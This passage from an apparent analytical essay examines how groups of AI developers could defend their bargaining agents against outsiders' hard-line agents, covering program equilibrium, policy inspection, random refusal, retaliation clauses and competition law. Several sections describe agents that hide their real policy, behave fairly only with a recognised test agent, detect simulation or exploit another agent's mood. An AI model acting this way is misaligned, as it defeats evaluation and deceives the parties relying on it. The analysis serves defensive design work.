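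Outsiders must also believe the announcement. A signatory that faces a locked-in demand has a reason to make an exception. By the earlier calculation, demanding 80 still benefits an outsider that expects refusals less than 37.5% of the time. Signatories could lose less by accepting some unfair demands, but they would have to keep the refusal rate above that level.

### Three things a signatory could check

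Signatories could check whether the other agent's developer has joined the agreement, what policy the agent follows, or how it has behaved before.

| Test | What signatories need | Hard-line agents that could pass | Reciprocal agents that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | A list of signatories | One that a signatory deploys | Any that an outsider deploys |
| Policy | Access to the program or model that will act | One that hides its real policy | One that is too complex to analyse |
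| Past behaviour | A reliable record | One that behaves well until the stakes are high | One with no record |

Membership is the easiest criterion to check, and reserving concessions for members gives developers a reason to join. But membership is weak evidence of how a particular agent will bargain, since a company can instruct a signatory's model to hold out for 80.

Past behaviour is more informative, but current language models make poor use of it. Tewolde reports an experiment in which six models played social dilemmas, games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.072 without any help. When they met new partners and could see those partners' recent records, they averaged 0.321. When they could also see the records of those partners' former partners, the average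 fell to 0.227, perhaps because the extra information was confusing. With repeated play against the same partner, the average was 0.587.

Tewolde stresses that these figures describe particular implementations. Another way of presenting records might do better. Contracts that made payments depend on the players' actions scored highest, at 0.801. Signatories that can make an enforceable contract with an outsider may have less need to judge its agent.

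A good record is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave when its incentives change. In the catering experiment, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically a reliable customer until the last payment. Inspecting the policy could in principle reveal such a plan in advance.

### A program that trusts only its copies

Computer scientists study policy inspection through program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

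The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University described in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 podcast interview with Filan, each player either gives the other 3 units (cooperates) or takes 1 unit for itself (defects). If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Without programs, each player gets 1 more unit by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

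Suppose one player submits CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The other player gets 3 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else. If both players submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate, and neither player gains by changing its program.

If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, an extra space in the other program's code would prevent cooperation, as Oesterheld pointed out to Filan. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A membership test can have the same effect, because two groups of developers could adopt equally reciprocal agreements and still refuse to conciliate with each other's agents.

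### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues designed programs that choose based on what the other program will do, not how its code is written. FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate.

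When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof about a program that is searching for a proof about it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. Under the theorem, a proof system that can show "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof and cooperates, even if the two programs are written in different programming languages.

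FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 3 units where it could have had 4. PrudentBot avoids this by looking for two proofs before it cooperates:

- that the other program will cooperate with PrudentBot;
- that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and takes 4 units. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots because they meet both conditions. Like FairBot, it never cooperates with a defector, because it cannot prove that a defector meets the first condition.

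PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger proof system for its second search, which looks for a proof that FairBot would defect against a defector. To find one, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's own search for a proof would fail. That requires assuming that FairBot's proof system is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. The stronger system includes this assumption.

The table shows what each program earns with Oesterheld's payoffs.

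| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot. They argue that many things behave like unconditional cooperators without deserving consideration, such as a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. This argument may not persuade signatories when the other agent represents a person or a company. A signatory's agent that copied PrudentBot would demand 80 units from any outsider willing to accept 20, which is the exploitation the signatories want to prevent.

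But leaving unconditional cooperators alone also carries a risk. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, simulated populations of eight programs in which more successful programs became more common. One was a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Every starting mix ended in full cooperation, but in most runs FairBot survived alongside unconditional cooperators, which earned just as much. If the unconditional cooperators then became common by chance, defectors could exploit them, much as greedy agents exploited responsive ones in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulation. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators itself, which would keep their numbers down.

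### Who has to prove what

A signatory could reverse FairBot's default and cooperate unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this seemingly friendlier program loses to their version of FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so by symmetry the two must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Two copies of the friendlier program also defect against each other, through the same kind of self-fulfilling reasoning that leads two FairBots to cooperate.

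The result is about small programs in one game, but it suggests that signatories should withhold concessions until an agent has shown that it reciprocates. If they instead concede until someone proves that an agent is hard-line, an outsider can win concessions just by making its agent difficult to analyse.

### Why this does not settle how to divide 100 units

In the Prisoner's Dilemma only one outcome looks like cooperation, so FairBot's designers did not have to choose among several. Two equally careful programs can still fail to agree on how to divide the 100 units. Suppose A's program deals only if it can prove that B's program will leave it 50, and B's program deals only if it can prove that A's will leave it 60. Neither finds its proof, so both get nothing. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like theirs face a coordination or bargaining problem in other games, and that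 their results offer no guidance on how to resolve it.

Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs can enforce a lopsided outcome. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With his payoffs, the first player averages 1.8 units and the second 3.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would otherwise always defect, leaving the first with at most 1. Game theorists often welcome the range of outcomes that programs can sustain, but Oesterheld has mixed feelings because many of them are bad for somebody.

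The 100-unit game has the same difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if two fixed actions form an equilibrium in the original game, programs that always take those actions form an equilibrium in the program game, where agents can read each other's programs. Divisions of 80–20 and 50–50 are therefore both still equilibria. Inspection helps signatories enforce a standard of fairness, but they still have to choose one or accept several, as Stastny and colleagues' more flexible agents did. Programs that renegotiate after their demands clash might waste less, but they also need a way to settle on a division.

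### Hard-line agents that pass the test

Although an outsider that runs the signatories' whole policy does no harm, because its agent reciprocates, one that copies only the features used to test for reciprocation is a danger. Oesterheld told Filan about an early program tournament in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he recalls, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

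Language models may be vulnerable to a similar trick. In another experiment that Tewolde describes, models generally cooperated more when they saw a higher score for how similar their partner was to them. Arbitrary scores had nearly the same effect as scores from a meaningful evaluation. An outsider might therefore win concessions simply by claiming that its agent resembles the signatories' agents.

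Copied wording doesn't help an opponent exploit FairBot, because FairBot's choice depends on what the other program will do. But this protection works only because the rules of a program game guarantee that the program shown is the one that acts. An outside developer could publish a reciprocal policy and deploy a different one. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial.

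Testing an agent against a stand-in is also risky. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any program it can prove would cooperate with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot can exploit JustBot. Similarly, if signatories certified agents by having them negotiate with a standard test agent, an outsider could build an agent that recognises the test agent and negotiates fairly only with it.

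A signatory could also deploy a reciprocal agent for most of its business and a hard-line agent for the rest. Under a membership test, both agents pass and the hard-line one collects 80. Records of past behaviour may not help either. If the record belongs to the developer, the hard-line agent benefits from the reciprocal one's good conduct. If each agent has its own record, the developer can replace an agent when its record becomes bad. Similarly, after entering a tournament that allowed up to three programs per person, Filan noticed that he could have written two programs that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else's.

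Signatories would solve this by inspecting agents' policies, and they would not have to do so before every encounter. If they always recognise a hard-line policy, they need only check an agent before slightly more than 37.5% of its encounters, because demanding 80 stops being worthwhile when it is refused more often than that. Penalising all of a developer's agents for the conduct of one would deter the practice with fewer inspections, but it could also punish honest mistakes.

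### Honest agents that fail it

An outsider that can't prove its policy loses nothing by asking for 50, because signatories accept that demand from anyone, but it has a problem if it sincerely believes it deserves 60.

Suppose a signatory meets 100 outside agents. Thirty are sincere agents like this one, which refuse anything less than 60, and 70 are opportunists, which demand whatever the limit allows. The signatory gets 4,000 units if its limit is 60 for everyone and 3,500 if its limit is 50. If it instead accepts 60 only from agents that can prove they reciprocate and keeps the limit at 50 for everyone else, it gets 3,500 from the opportunists and 40 from each sincere agent that can prove it reciprocates. This beats the uniform limit of 60 if at least 13 of the 30 sincere agents can do so. It also gives opportunists no reason to start demanding 60.

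If fewer can prove it, the conditional policy does worse than the uniform limit, at least until more outsiders learn to exploit that limit. Signatories could make this less likely by publishing the test and helping small developers meet it.

Some honest agents will probably fail any test. Barasz and colleagues describe slower versions of FairBot, which cooperate only after more elaborate reasoning. They report that if a program of the type they study defects against unconditional defectors, it will also fail to cooperate with sufficiently slow versions. A test strict enough to exclude every hard-line agent may therefore also exclude some reciprocal ones.

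### What developers can verify in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made it easier to inspect policies written as short programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, by now an old model, was right 84.2% of the time even after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

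An error rate of about 16% might be tolerable, because a hard-line agent that passed inspection that often would average about 13 units against signatories, far less than the 50 it could get by asking for half. But the strategies in this test were not designed to deceive, and an outsider could try many versions of its agent until one reliably passed.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The agents revised their programs over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some were instructed to deceive their opponents where that would help. They exploited cooperative agents moderately but did not substantially outperform their opponents overall. The programs' use of the opponent's code peaked in the first round and then dropped sharply, as the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds. So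 inspecting an opponent's code may matter most at a first meeting, when there is no record of past play.

Formal proof has also advanced, but only for very simple programs. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs, to check their results for programs that play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. This took about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of them written by AI agents. The outcome for some pairs of programs is still unknown because it depends on whether one program can prove, within its limits, that the other's search will fail. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes a looser approach, using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies.

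Today's most capable agents are harder to inspect because their policies are in the weights of neural networks. Showing the other side an agent's instructions reveals only part of its policy, since the same instructions can produce different behaviour in different models. A digital fingerprint of the weights could show that a developer has not swapped the model, but not how the model will bargain.

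A signatory that cannot read a model might still be able to run it. Oesterheld described to Filan a program that has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Two such programs would simulate each other, but the chance of unconditional cooperation ensures that they eventually stop. If that chance is 5%, they need about 20 nested simulations on average, and a program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time.

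Simulation fails if the model can detect it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if an agent is tested only on a set of cases, its developer can make it behave differently in all others. More generally, they prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the program game has the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes as the game without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Inspecting agents that can be replaced in this way would not protect signatories.

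Partial information can still help when it reveals something about behaviour. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information programs could get about each other. But a program that acts on partial information can make mistakes. If it cooperates whenever at least 90% of the programs that fit the evidence would cooperate, it can be exploited by a defector that fits the same evidence as nine cooperators.

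Developers may also refuse the access that inspection requires. The policy institute Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Some developers might disclose their policies only to those that disclose theirs in return.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by putting the commitment in a short program instead of in the model itself. As in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, a language model could write a program that makes the demand on its behalf, and the other side would inspect that program instead of the model's weights. Both sides would still need assurance that the program controls the final decision, and a short program might handle an unusual dispute badly. But signatories could verify much more about such a program than about a large neural network.

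## Refusal and retaliation against hard demands

Signatories that cannot inspect an outsider's agent can still respond to what it demands. They could refuse hard demands during the negotiation often enough that outsiders don't benefit from making them. They could also agree to penalise an outsider afterwards by refusing later deals with it. Both defences require signatories to give something up, and they deter only outsiders that expect signatories to carry them out.

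### Unfair deals that leave the other side worse off

An agent that refuses every demand above 50 is safe from exploitation, but gets nothing from a partner that sincerely believes it deserves a little more. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a middle course, in which the agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side ends up with less than it would have received from a fair one.

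Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times by agents that can read each other's code. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent offers to cooperate in three of the four rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first agent 14 and the second 9. Yudkowsky would refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because an agent known to accept such offers will never get a better one. He would accept a deal that gave him 10 and the other side 11, because the other side would still get less than the 12 it could have had by being fair.

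The same idea works for the 100 units. Suppose A believes in equal division and B sincerely believes it deserves 60. Each lists its ideal deal and others it would accept, all of them worse for both sides. For every 5 units A drops below 50, it insists that B drop 1 unit below 50. For every 5 units B drops below 60, it insists that A drop 1 unit below 40. The lists meet where A gets 37.5 and B gets 47.5. The other 15 units go to waste, perhaps because the two agree on a smaller deal. B would have had 50 under A's standard, and A would have had 40 under B's, so neither gains by rejecting the other's standard. If B had exaggerated and claimed to deserve 80, the lists would have met at 12.5 for A and 42.5 for B. The exaggeration would have left B with 5 fewer units and A with 25 fewer.

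Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested giving each side what the other considers its fair share. A would get 40 and B would get 50, wasting only 10 units. But B's share would then depend entirely on A's standard, so B could claim to deserve 80 without losing anything, leaving A with 20. Another commenter pointed out that some agents will hurt the other side when they have nothing to lose, so even a tiny penalty for overclaiming is better than none.

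Yudkowsky added that the penalty has to account for the other side's alternatives. Suppose a signatory responds to an outsider's demand for 80% of the gains by agreeing to only half the usual quantity. The outsider gets 40 units from that deal instead of 50, but if it can buy the other half from a second signatory on the same terms, it ends up with 80. Signatories therefore have to coordinate their responses or know what the outsider has already obtained elsewhere.

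Garrabrant (2017) formalized the idea in *Cooperative Oracles*. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. From the outcomes in everyone's fair set, the players pick one that is Pareto-optimal among them. Garrabrant proves that such an outcome exists if, roughly speaking, each player always has some response to the others that it considers fair, and these responses don't jump abruptly as the others change their behaviour.

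In one of his examples, two players each get 1 unit if both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and nothing if both defect. Each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it insists that the other get less than 0.8, by 0.1 units for every unit of its own shortfall. Because these standards conflict, the only Pareto-optimal outcome acceptable to both gives each about 0.77, nearly a quarter less than if both had cooperated.

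The proof guarantees that the fair sets overlap, but not that the overlap contains a good outcome. If an outsider regards only its own demand for 80 as fair and a signatory never accepts a demand above 50, the overlap contains only disagreement. Garrabrant also considers a player that accepts any outcome in which it cooperates. Its payoff can be anything from −1 to 1, depending on which of several acceptable outcomes the procedure picks. This player resembles a signatory with an unlimited conciliatory policy.

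### Refusing at random

Many disputes cannot be made smaller. Two agents negotiating a single contract, for example, either sign it or don't. The reference article *Ultimatum Game* describes a later suggestion by Yudkowsky for handling such disputes by refusing at random. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of some money, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky's responder accepts any offer it considers fair and refuses lower offers with a probability just high enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If the proposer tries to keep $6 out of $10, the responder accepts 83% of the time, so the proposer averages $4.98 instead of the $5 it could have had by offering an even split.

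In the running example, demanding 80 stops being worthwhile once partners refuse it more than 37.5% of the time, so signatories can deter the demand by accepting it with any probability below 62.5%. If they accept it with 60% probability, the outsider averages 48 units and the signatory averages 12.

Until outsiders adapt, a signatory that refuses hard demands at random loses 8 units per encounter compared with always conceding, while one that refuses every time loses 20. If outsiders take a year to replace their agents, the signatory breaks even about three months later with random refusal and about eight months later if it refuses every time. Random refusal is worthwhile if just over a fifth of outsiders ever adapt; the threshold for refusing every time is 40%.

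Random refusal also handles sincere partners fairly well without testing their sincerity. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 outside agents sincerely insist on 60 and the other 70 are opportunists. If the signatory accepts demands for 60 with probability 0.8, an opportunist that asked for 60 would average 48, so it asks for 50. The signatory then gets 3,500 units from the opportunists and about 960 from the sincere agents, for a total of 4,460, compared with 4,000 under a uniform limit of 60. Only a test that nearly all the sincere agents could pass would do better. However, a fifth of honest disagreements still end with nothing under random refusal.

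Even if signatories refuse a demand for 80 often enough to make it unprofitable, a few other agents that always accept it can make it profitable again. If signatories accept with probability 0.6, this happens once those agents make up more than one in 16 of the outsider's partners. If signatories accept with probability 0.5, it takes more than one in four. By accepting with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, a signatory loses only 2 units on average each time it faces the demand. *Ultimatum Game* suggests that a similar concern could explain why people punish low offers so heavily. In the experiments it cites, people accepted $2 out of $10 only 27% of the time, so a proposer who tried to keep $8 averaged $2.16.

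People were more forgiving when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more than $2. This is reasonable if the limit is outside the proposer's control, but an outsider could imitate such a limit by building an agent that can't ask for less than 80. *Ultimatum Game* distinguishes a robot designed to make a greedy demand from a field that yields little grain. A signatory gains nothing by refusing the grain, but if it makes an exception for the robot, developers will build more robots like it. Signatories should therefore refuse a demand with the same probability whether or not the agent making it could back down.

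### When disagreement does damage

The acceptance probability has to change if a failed negotiation harms both sides beyond the lost deal. Suppose each side loses *c* units. An outsider that demands 80 then averages less than 50 if the signatory accepts with a probability below (50 + *c*)/(80 + *c*). As *c* increases, fewer refusals are needed to deter the outsider, but each refusal hurts the signatory more.

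| Damage to each side | Acceptance probability at which demanding 80 stops paying | Signatory's average at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 40 | 75% | 5 |
| 100 | 83.3% | 0 |
| 250 | 90.9% | −4.5 |

With damage of 40, the signatory averages only 5 units against a hard-line agent, whereas conceding would have given it 20. The average never falls below −10, however large the damage, because the signatory refuses less often when refusal is more destructive. This limit offers some reassurance over many encounters, but in a single dispute with damage of 250, the signatory has a 9% chance of losing 250 units to deter someone else.

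The result also depends on both sides losing equally when bargaining fails. If the signatory loses 200 units and the outsider loses nothing, the signatory still has to refuse hard demands at least 37.5% of the time, and at that rate its average payoff is −62.5 units. A signatory with much more to lose than the outsider cannot defend itself this way without large losses.

### Whether agents would carry out the refusals

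Once an outsider has locked in its demand, refusing only leaves the signatory worse off. If the draw comes up "refuse" and disagreement means a loss of 40 units, the signatory loses those 40 on top of the 20 it gives up. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) explains that, in standard game theory, a rational responder never rejects a positive offer in the ultimatum game, although people often do.

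Language models often reject low offers too. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies that found this, but notes that models stop rejecting such offers when researchers explicitly tell them to act as purely rational maximisers. A company that instructs its agent to get the best price could therefore unintentionally stop the agent from refusing low offers.

Refusals can also become rarer over repeated rounds. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) simulated 300 pairs of language-model agents playing ten rounds of the ultimatum game. The average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. Responders rejected up to 19% of offers in the middle rounds, but only around 2% by the end. If the stake was 100 units, as seems likely from the figures, responders would have had to reject nearly a third of offers as low as 26.9 to make them less profitable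 for proposers than an accepted even split.

The refusal rate also depends on mood. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced emotions in language models before showing them unfair offers, and most of the models rejected more offers when made sad or disgusted. An outsider might be able to get a signatory's agent to accept more unfair offers by putting it in a forgiving mood, though the study did not test that.

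For these reasons, signatories probably shouldn't leave refusals to a model's judgement. Instead, a short program could draw a random number that both sides can check, and use it to decide whether to accept or refuse. Outsiders could verify the announced rate over many small deals, since an agent that claims to accept 60% of hard demands should refuse about eight out of 20. In a single large dispute there is no record to check, so the draw would have to be visible and binding.

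Some evidence suggests that random refusals can change a bargainer's behaviour. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one neural network learned to make offers and another learned to accept or reject them. At first the responding network accepted any offer that gave it some reward, and the proposing network took most of the value. Once the responding network began refusing some offers, the proposing network made fairer ones. Both networks were still learning, whereas an agent bound to demand 80 will keep demanding it unless its developer replaces the agent.

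The people an agent represents may tolerate its refusals. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people judged it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. But a client might feel differently if a random draw led the agent to refuse an offer and lose a valuable contract.

### Outsiders that do not respond to the policy

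In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that committing to fair demands and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves bargaining only under strong assumptions. Either nearly all capable agents must adopt the same policy, or the other side must choose its policy in response to the commitment. He sees no reason to be confident that the other side will do so. A signatory does not adjust its policy to the outsider's because that would invite exploitation, and the outsider may reason the same way. The outsider may also demand 80 unconditionally because it expects many agents to comply with unconditional demands.

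This objection is weaker against the outsiders considered here than against bargainers in general. To exploit a published policy, an outsider must have read it and responded to it. If signatories accept demands for 80 only 60% of the time under the policy, the outsider has no reason to demand 80. The objection is still just as strong against developers that fixed their agents' demands before the announcement, or that expect signatories to abandon the policy under pressure.

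DiGiovanni also doubts that every agent would take part in Yudkowsky's procedure of exchanging lists. An agent that joins removes the danger of a damaging conflict, so its opponent may demand more, as it would if the agent had promised to back down. The opponent could promise not to, but this is hard to verify because it concerns what the opponent would have demanded in different circumstances. Random refusal doesn't require the outsider's participation, so it is more practical for signatories facing developers that haven't agreed to anything.

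### Penalising a demand afterwards

Some hard demands succeed because the signatory fails to recognise them. An outsider may hide its demand for 80 units in a complicated contract or invent an alternative offer that seems to justify it. A retaliation clause, which obliges signatories to penalise agents that make hard demands, is meant for such cases.

Suppose signatories detect a hard demand with probability *q* and then refuse the outsider's next *k* encounters, each worth 50 units to the outsider. The outsider gains 30 from the demand and loses 50*qk* on average from the refusals, so the demand leaves it worse off if *qk* exceeds 0.6. Signatories therefore need to refuse two encounters if they detect half of all hard demands, and seven if they detect one in ten.

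The threshold is the same for an outsider that demands 80 whenever signatories will deal with it. After each success, the outsider loses an average of *qk* encounters, so it averages 80/(1 + *qk*) per encounter, which is below 50 when *qk* exceeds 0.6.

Signatories could raise *q* by acting on weaker evidence, but they would then punish more honest partners. With a penalty of seven encounters and a 1% false-alarm rate, 1,000 honest deals would lead to 70 refused encounters. Honest outsiders would lose 3,500 units, and so would the signatories.

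Whether signatories can deter hard demands can depend on who sees the evidence. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) analyses a player who claims resources and another who sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Noisier observation increases the risk of conflict. If the two meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both sides see the signal the responder acts on, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it. Signatories therefore have a reason to show an outsider the evidence against it, even if this reveals something about how they detect hard demands.

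The penalty also has to reach someone who can change the agent. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had small language models play a ten-round game in which players contribute to a common pool. People usually contribute less as such a game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. Teo concludes that the models did not revise their beliefs about the other players between rounds. If an outsider's agent is similarly static, it will repeat its demand after every penalty until its developer notices the losses and intervenes.

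### Who pays for the punishment

If the signatories refuse two encounters with the outsider, the outsider loses 100 units, but the signatories also lose 100 unless they can find other partners. The demand they are punishing took 30 units from one of them, so refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents many later demands.

Retaliation is also harder to carry out than an immediate refusal. A signatory that refuses a demand for 80 gives up 20 units. But after gaining from the hard demand, the outsider can go back to asking for 50, and a signatory that refuses that demand gives up 50. That signatory may not be the one that lost 30 units earlier, so each signatory has good reason to let the others refuse.

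Economists call this a second-order dilemma. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied it in an experiment where language-model agents could contribute to a common pool and, in each round, could join a group whose members could sanction one another. Sanctions can increase cooperation, but the agent that imposes them has to give up some of its own resources. Reasoning models tended to become free-riders. Agents that won't contribute to a common pool may also be unwilling to help enforce shared rules.

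Signatories could treat dealing with a penalised outsider as a breach of the agreement. They would then have to detect and punish such deals, which raises the same problem in a milder form. They could also share the losses from refusing. If ten signatories split the losses from two refused encounters equally, each would lose 10 units, instead of one member losing 100 or two losing 50 each.

A surcharge would leave signatories better off than a refusal. Suppose they settle with a penalised outsider at 60–40 in their own favour instead of turning it away. The outsider loses only 10 units per encounter, so *qk* has to exceed 3, and signatories that detect half of all hard demands must keep up the surcharge for seven encounters. But they gain 10 units each time, so they have no reason to leave enforcement to others. However, a signatory would also gain by accusing an innocent outsider, so someone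 else should decide whether the surcharge is due.

### Escalation and threats

An outsider may see a refusal as an offence and retaliate. Suppose each refused encounter has a probability *r* of being taken as a new offence, which leads the offended side to refuse another *k* encounters. One penalty then leads to a total of *k*/(1 − *kr*) refusals on average. If *r* is 10%, a penalty of two encounters grows to 2.5 on average, but a penalty of seven grows to more than 23. If *r* is above one in seven, a penalty of seven encounters has no finite average length. Short penalties are much safer, but they are practical only if signatories are good at detecting hard demands. The clause should also set a definite end to each penalty, given what Stastny and colleagues proved about agents that punish each other forever.

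An outsider could fairly object that the clause is itself a threat, since signatories promise to do something that hurts both sides unless the outsider changes its behaviour. One commenter called Yudkowsky's rule blackmail for the same reason, but was willing to accept it because the other side would lose almost nothing by complying and the penalty could be tiny, unlike that of a retaliation clause with seven refusals.

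An outsider could even publish a mirror image of the clause, under which its agents demand 80 and refuse seven further encounters with any signatory that says no. The two clauses use the same mechanism and differ in whether an impartial standard supports the demand behind them. The signatories' clause passes this test only if it also applies to their own hard demands and spares partners that follow a different impartial standard. If it penalised everyone who asked for more than 50, signatories could force equal division on a partner that had contributed 80% of the inputs.

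How others interpret the punishment matters too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, while carrying out a threat makes later threats more believable. It also suggests, with considerable uncertainty, that carrying out threats usually damages the threatener's reputation on balance. Developers who see signatories punish an outsider might conclude that hard demands don't work, or that the signatories are dangerous to deal with. Publishing the evidence and keeping the penalty short should make the first conclusion more likely.

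### Charging developers for staying out

Signatories could penalise developers for staying out of the agreement, rather than for what they do as outsiders, which is what a retaliation clause penalises. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar approach for climate policy. His paper *Climate Clubs* (2015) describes a group of countries that commit to a minimum domestic carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the group. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would attract many members as long as the carbon price was no more than $50 per ton. He also concludes, much as Barrett does, that without penalties on outsiders, only coalitions that achieve very little are stable.

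Nordhaus distinguishes internal penalties, which use only the moves of the original game, from external penalties, which change its payoffs. Polluting more in response to another country's pollution is an internal penalty, while taxing imports in response to whaling is an external one. He cites Barrett's finding that the few treaties that substantially raise countries' efforts to provide global public goods include external penalties.

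For AI developers, refusing to bargain with an outsider's agents is an internal penalty. An external penalty might be a higher fee for using a payment network, dispute-resolution service or other facility that signatories run together. A fee costs signatories much less than a refused deal, so it could satisfy one of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club, that members can exclude or penalise non-members at fairly low cost to themselves.

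The club works better alongside refusal than in place of it, because refusal lowers the fee needed to keep developers in. Under the conciliatory policy with a limit of 80, the first of ten developers to leave gains 30 units per encounter. The fee would have to exceed that amount, which is 60% of what a member earns. If signatories already refuse or randomly reject demands above 50, leaving brings no such gain, and even a small fee could be enough.

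Unlike the retaliation clause, a charge for staying out can also punish a developer that treats everyone fairly. A country outside the climate club still pollutes, but a developer outside the bargaining agreement may have agents that ask for 50, in which case the charge punishes it only for declining to join. A large group could use such charges to impose a poor standard on everyone else.

### What competition law may forbid

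A company acting alone can generally choose its partners, but an agreement among rivals to stop dealing with someone, known as a group boycott or joint refusal to deal, may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both restrict agreements between companies that limit competition. An enforceable retaliation clause would be such an agreement, and stronger enforcement would make it clearer evidence that the companies coordinated their refusals.

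Claiming to be defending themselves against exploitation may not protect signatories legally. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of clothing makers that refused to sell to shops stocking copies of their designs. The makers made a similar argument, that they were defending themselves against piracy, but the Court did not accept it as a justification.

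American courts have since become more willing to look at a boycott's effects before condemning it. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. It reserved automatic condemnation for cases such as those where the group has market power or controls something competitors need. This approach might help a small group of developers, but it might not help a group that included most of the leading AI companies, whose refusals would deter outsiders most. EU law can exempt an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, but only if its restrictions are indispensable and leave substantial competition in place.

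Even without a retaliation clause, a shared policy of asking for half of the gains may look like an agreement on prices if signatories' agents sell competing products. Developers would face less legal risk if each decided independently when to refuse a demand, or if a law or regulator set the rule. Independent refusals would fit Yudkowsky's approach, which needs no coordination within a single negotiation, better than they would fit a clause that requires several companies to turn away the same outsider. It is uncertain how courts would treat any of these arrangements for AI agents.

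### No better terms for outsiders

Signatories could also agree never to give an outsider better terms than they give each other. Since signatories settle at 50 among themselves, an outsider in the same position could get no more than 50. This would remove the main advantage of staying out of the agreement.

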